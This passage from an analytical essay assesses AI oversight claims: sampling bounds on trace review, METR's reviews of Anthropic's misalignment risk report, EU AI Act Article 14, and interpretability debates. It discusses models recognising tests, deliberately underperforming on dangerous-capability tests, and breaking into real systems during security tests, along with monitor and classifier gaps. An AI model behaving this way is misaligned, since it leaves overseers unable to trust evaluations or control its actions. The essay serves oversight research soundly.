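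The result doesn't support the claim "the model's reasoning is transparent". The reviewers read 0.3 percent of the traces and would have missed about two fifths of the violations in them, and nobody tested whether the model wrote down the reasoning that mattered. The result doesn't support "the model takes no unauthorised actions" either, since the reviewers' findings are consistent with about 1,700 traces with violations over the month.

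By the same arithmetic, the reviewers would have to read 50,000 traces without finding a bad one to support the stronger claim that fewer than one trace a day is bad. That would take them about 66,700 hours, or more than four and a half years, and the developer would probably have replaced the model long before then. A developer who needs this claim has to find a faster check or restrict what the model is allowed to do.

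### Which claims are stronger

Claims about oversight fall into a rough order, from strongest to weakest:

1. Someone has checked every case in full.
2. A machine has checked a proof, and people have confirmed that its specification is the one that matters.
3. Someone has checked a random sample, and the claim gives the resulting bound.
4. A protocol such as debate would expose a false answer, under assumptions that the claim names.
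5. The evidence is open to inspection, but nobody has inspected it.

First place requires a checker who notices every flaw, and people miss some. If three of one day's 10,000 traces were bad and the five reviewers read every trace, they would still miss all three 6 percent of the time. A proof checker is much more dependable, so when a claim can be stated exactly, a machine-checked proof often deserves more trust than a full human reading. The proof ranks second because it doesn't cover anything outside the specification.

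A claim based on sampling ranks above one based on a protocol such as debate because an overseer can test what sampling depends on, by making the random draw in public and planting flaws. A claim based on debate has to assume that the second AI is as capable as the first, that the argument is robust, and that the person at the end answers correctly. Nobody has measured how often all three assumptions hold in real oversight work. With such measurements, debate could rank above sampling, especially for brittle claims, where a sample is of little use.

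For the bottom of the list, it helps to separate explainable models from explained ones, as Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) do in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*. They call a model *explainable* if an accurate explanation exists that its audience can understand and use, and *explained* only to the extent that someone has produced and verified that explanation. They divide a model into parts and require a hypothesis about what each part does, evidence for that hypothesis, and an explanation of how the parts combine. For example, someone may have verified that one part of a medical model computes a risk from age and another computes a risk from blood pressure, without knowing whether the model adds or multiplies the two.

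Merry and colleagues then measure how much of the model, and how many of the combinations, the verified explanation covers. They achieved full coverage for PREDICT, a statistical model that doctors in New Zealand use to estimate heart disease risk. PREDICT is far simpler than a language model. An overseer can report coverage of traces in the same way. In the example, 900 of the 300,000 readable traces were read.

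A single piece of work may also need several claims of different strengths. If a machine has proved only part of what matters about an AI's bug fix, calling the whole change "verified" overstates the evidence for the rest.

### METR's review of a claim that risk was low

*Misalignment* means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Anthropic had previously rated it "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report by ai.rud.is.

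The first of the argument's eight main claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. The third is that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone undiscovered. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the way it trained the current models, and tests of their alignment. It thinks each of these, on its own, makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

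The combined strength of the four findings depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose each finding is three times as likely if the model is well aligned as if it is misaligned. Four independent findings would then favour good alignment by 81 to 1. If all four only reflect that models behave well when they recognise a test, together they favour it by just 3 to 1. One limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

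METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of this argument in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. One of them, Barnes, had reported the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but removed nothing. METR made small changes after hearing from Anthropic and kept its conclusions.

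The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The public version also left out examples that led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

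Jurkovic and colleagues accepted the conclusion but doubted the detection rate. METR (2026) had raised a similar concern in its March review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement with the report was about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, since the model might have recognised that it was being tested.

The October review therefore supports writing "Three outside reviewers read the company's internal account and think the risk in July 2026 was low, mainly because the models could not yet do enough harm", but not "METR has verified that the models are aligned".

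The supported sentence also needs a date, because a reason that relies on models' limited capabilities weakens as models improve. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

For the November assessment, METR had far more access, including extensive internal data, but its readers got less of the evidence. Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose the removals, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the July models posed a low risk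 of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers can check that METR had access and that it disclosed the redactions, but they have to trust METR for much of the reasoning.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They should also stay aware that people tend to rely too much on machines. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

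These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, they start in August 2028 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*). Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, which describes the original proposal, lists Article 14 among the duties that would start later.

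Article 14 of the Act sets no minimum for reviewer hours, the share of decisions that people check or the flaws they must catch. Article 13 does require instructions that state the computing resources a system needs, and Article 15 requires developers to declare its accuracy. A hospital that buys a high-risk system should therefore learn what hardware to install, but may not learn how many people it needs to oversee the system properly.

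Article 14 comes closest to specifying an amount of checking in its rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from street cameras. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each catches 60 percent of false matches, and their mistakes are unrelated, 16 percent of false matches will still get through.

A regulator could still interpret "effectively" as requiring enough time for each decision. Oversight that allows 3.6 seconds per decision is hard to call effective, and Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to give their overseers the necessary training, authority and support, which might include time. But the text requires only that people *can* oversee the system, which is close to the weakest kind of claim on the list. Under a generous reading, a company could comply by providing a good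 interface and a stop button, even if nobody had time to use them well.

### Whether someone has to understand the model's internals

*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues against forbidding important uses of a model until researchers can explain how it works inside. The paper accepts that evidence about a model's internals can reveal failures that tests miss, but calls it a fallacy to make this evidence the decisive condition for deployment. People may be able to check a system's outputs without understanding its internals, and a system that everyone understands may still be unfit for use if nobody monitors it or can withdraw it.

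They give two main reasons. First, a model can be good at one task and bad at a very similar one, so approval should cover a particular use rather than the whole model. In a field experiment they cite, AI helped consultants with many tasks, but consultants who used it on one complex management problem were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution. Second, societies already rely on experts whose thinking nobody can inspect. A surgeon gets a licence by passing exams and practising under supervision, without having to explain how her own mind works, and she can be sued or lose the licence if her results are bad.

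Konrad and colleagues propose six requirements: a defined area of use, outputs that others can check, monitoring after release, a named responsible party, a way for affected people to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing the system. Each requirement $v_i$ gets a 1 if the deployment meets it and a 0 if it doesn't, and the overall result is the lowest of the six:

$$\mathrm{VC}_{\min} = \min_i v_i.$$

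A single unmet requirement therefore blocks approval, however well the others are met. This is a demanding rule. In a 2024 review of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States, the documents for only 62 included a forward-looking study of how the device performed after release.

The scores don't show how much error a check leaves, though. The developer in the running example could score 1 for a statistically valid monitoring plan even if up to 56 bad traces a day were still possible. That number would have to come from the answers to the six questions about a claim.

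The opposing view is that behavioural evidence alone is too weak when the stakes are high. No sample of practical size can rule out a very rare catastrophe, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, and discusses the limits of each.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how the Alignment Research Center hopes to get around this. Researchers would watch structure form inside a model during training, use it to estimate how often the model would fail catastrophically, and then train the model to lower that estimate. They wouldn't need an example of the failure. Winer calls this a hoped-for pipeline, and no one can yet run it on a large model.

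Konrad and colleagues agree that looking inside a model is plausibly the most direct way to detect a hidden aim, but they argue that understanding a problem doesn't amount to controlling it. In one clinical study, researchers could detect information about a hazard in a model's internal activity 53 percentage points more often than the model's answers reflected it.

That result is a good argument against expecting interpretability to fix a model. But it also supports having overseers examine a model's internal activity to detect failures, because that activity contained a warning that the answers often lacked.

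The surgeon comparison works when the first failures are survivable. A hospital can notice that a surgeon's patients do badly and stop her from operating, and a lender can withdraw a credit model that treats applicants unfairly. Monitoring and withdrawal offer much less protection if the first failure is catastrophic. Konrad and colleagues have the better case for ordinary uses, where errors are frequent and reversible. Their opponents are right that behavioural evidence is not enough when the harm is rare and irreversible, but the internal evidence they want doesn't exist yet.

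For now, evidence that a model isn't capable of the worst outcomes fills the gap, as METR's October reasoning shows. This evidence is also behavioural, and Konrad and colleagues cite research in which models deliberately underperformed on tests of dangerous capabilities after being instructed or trained to. Where that evidence is insufficient, a developer can limit the model's access so that a failure is recoverable, or say plainly that no available check supports the claim.

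### Signs of an overstated claim

Most overstated claims leave out one of the six answers, and a reader can usually find the gap with a simple test.

| Warning sign | Test |
|---|---|
| The claim says that people *can* check the work | Ask how many items people checked last month, and out of how many |
| It reports no violations, without a sample size or detection rate | Ask for both and calculate the bound; if nobody has measured detection, plant some flaws |
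| The developer chose which cases to include | Compare the list with an independent count, such as server logs |
| The evidence comes from tests that the model could recognise | Look for the same result in ordinary use |
| It describes a safeguard as in place | Send the safeguard something it should block, and ask for its logs from the whole period |
| It presents a short explanation as complete | Use the explanation on a new input, and count everything else needed to apply it |
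| It says "formally verified" | Read the formal statement and see whether it is the claim in the headline |
| It says "independently reviewed" | Ask what the reviewers saw, who could veto the review and what readers can't see |
| It has no date or model version | Ask what change would make the developer withdraw it |

The test for safeguards would have been useful to Anthropic. According to ai.rud.is, the company downgraded its assessment of one category of chemical and biological risk after discovering that a *classifier*, a program that detects dangerous content, had a gap that no one noticed for eleven months.

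Anthropic's search for models that had broken into real computer systems during security tests initially missed an incident because it left out some relevant transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search covered the transcripts in which the company believed a model could have reached the internet, about 141,000 in all, and found three incidents. A fourth was in a set of transcripts that also had internet access but that the selection method had missed, so reading the original 141,000 more carefully would not have found it. Anthropic noticed the omission only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

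The company then widened the search to the 481 million transcripts mentioned earlier. An automated scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding all four incidents again is only a small test of the detection rate. A search that catches just 47 percent of incidents would still find all four about 5 percent of the time, so the true rate could be that low. If four more incidents existed, such a search would miss all of them about 8 percent of the time. The test is also weaker than these figures suggest, because Anthropic already knew about the four incidents when it designed the wider search. Planting a few dozen new ones, unknown to the people who built the search, would show much more precisely how many incidents a search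 that reports "no others" could have missed.
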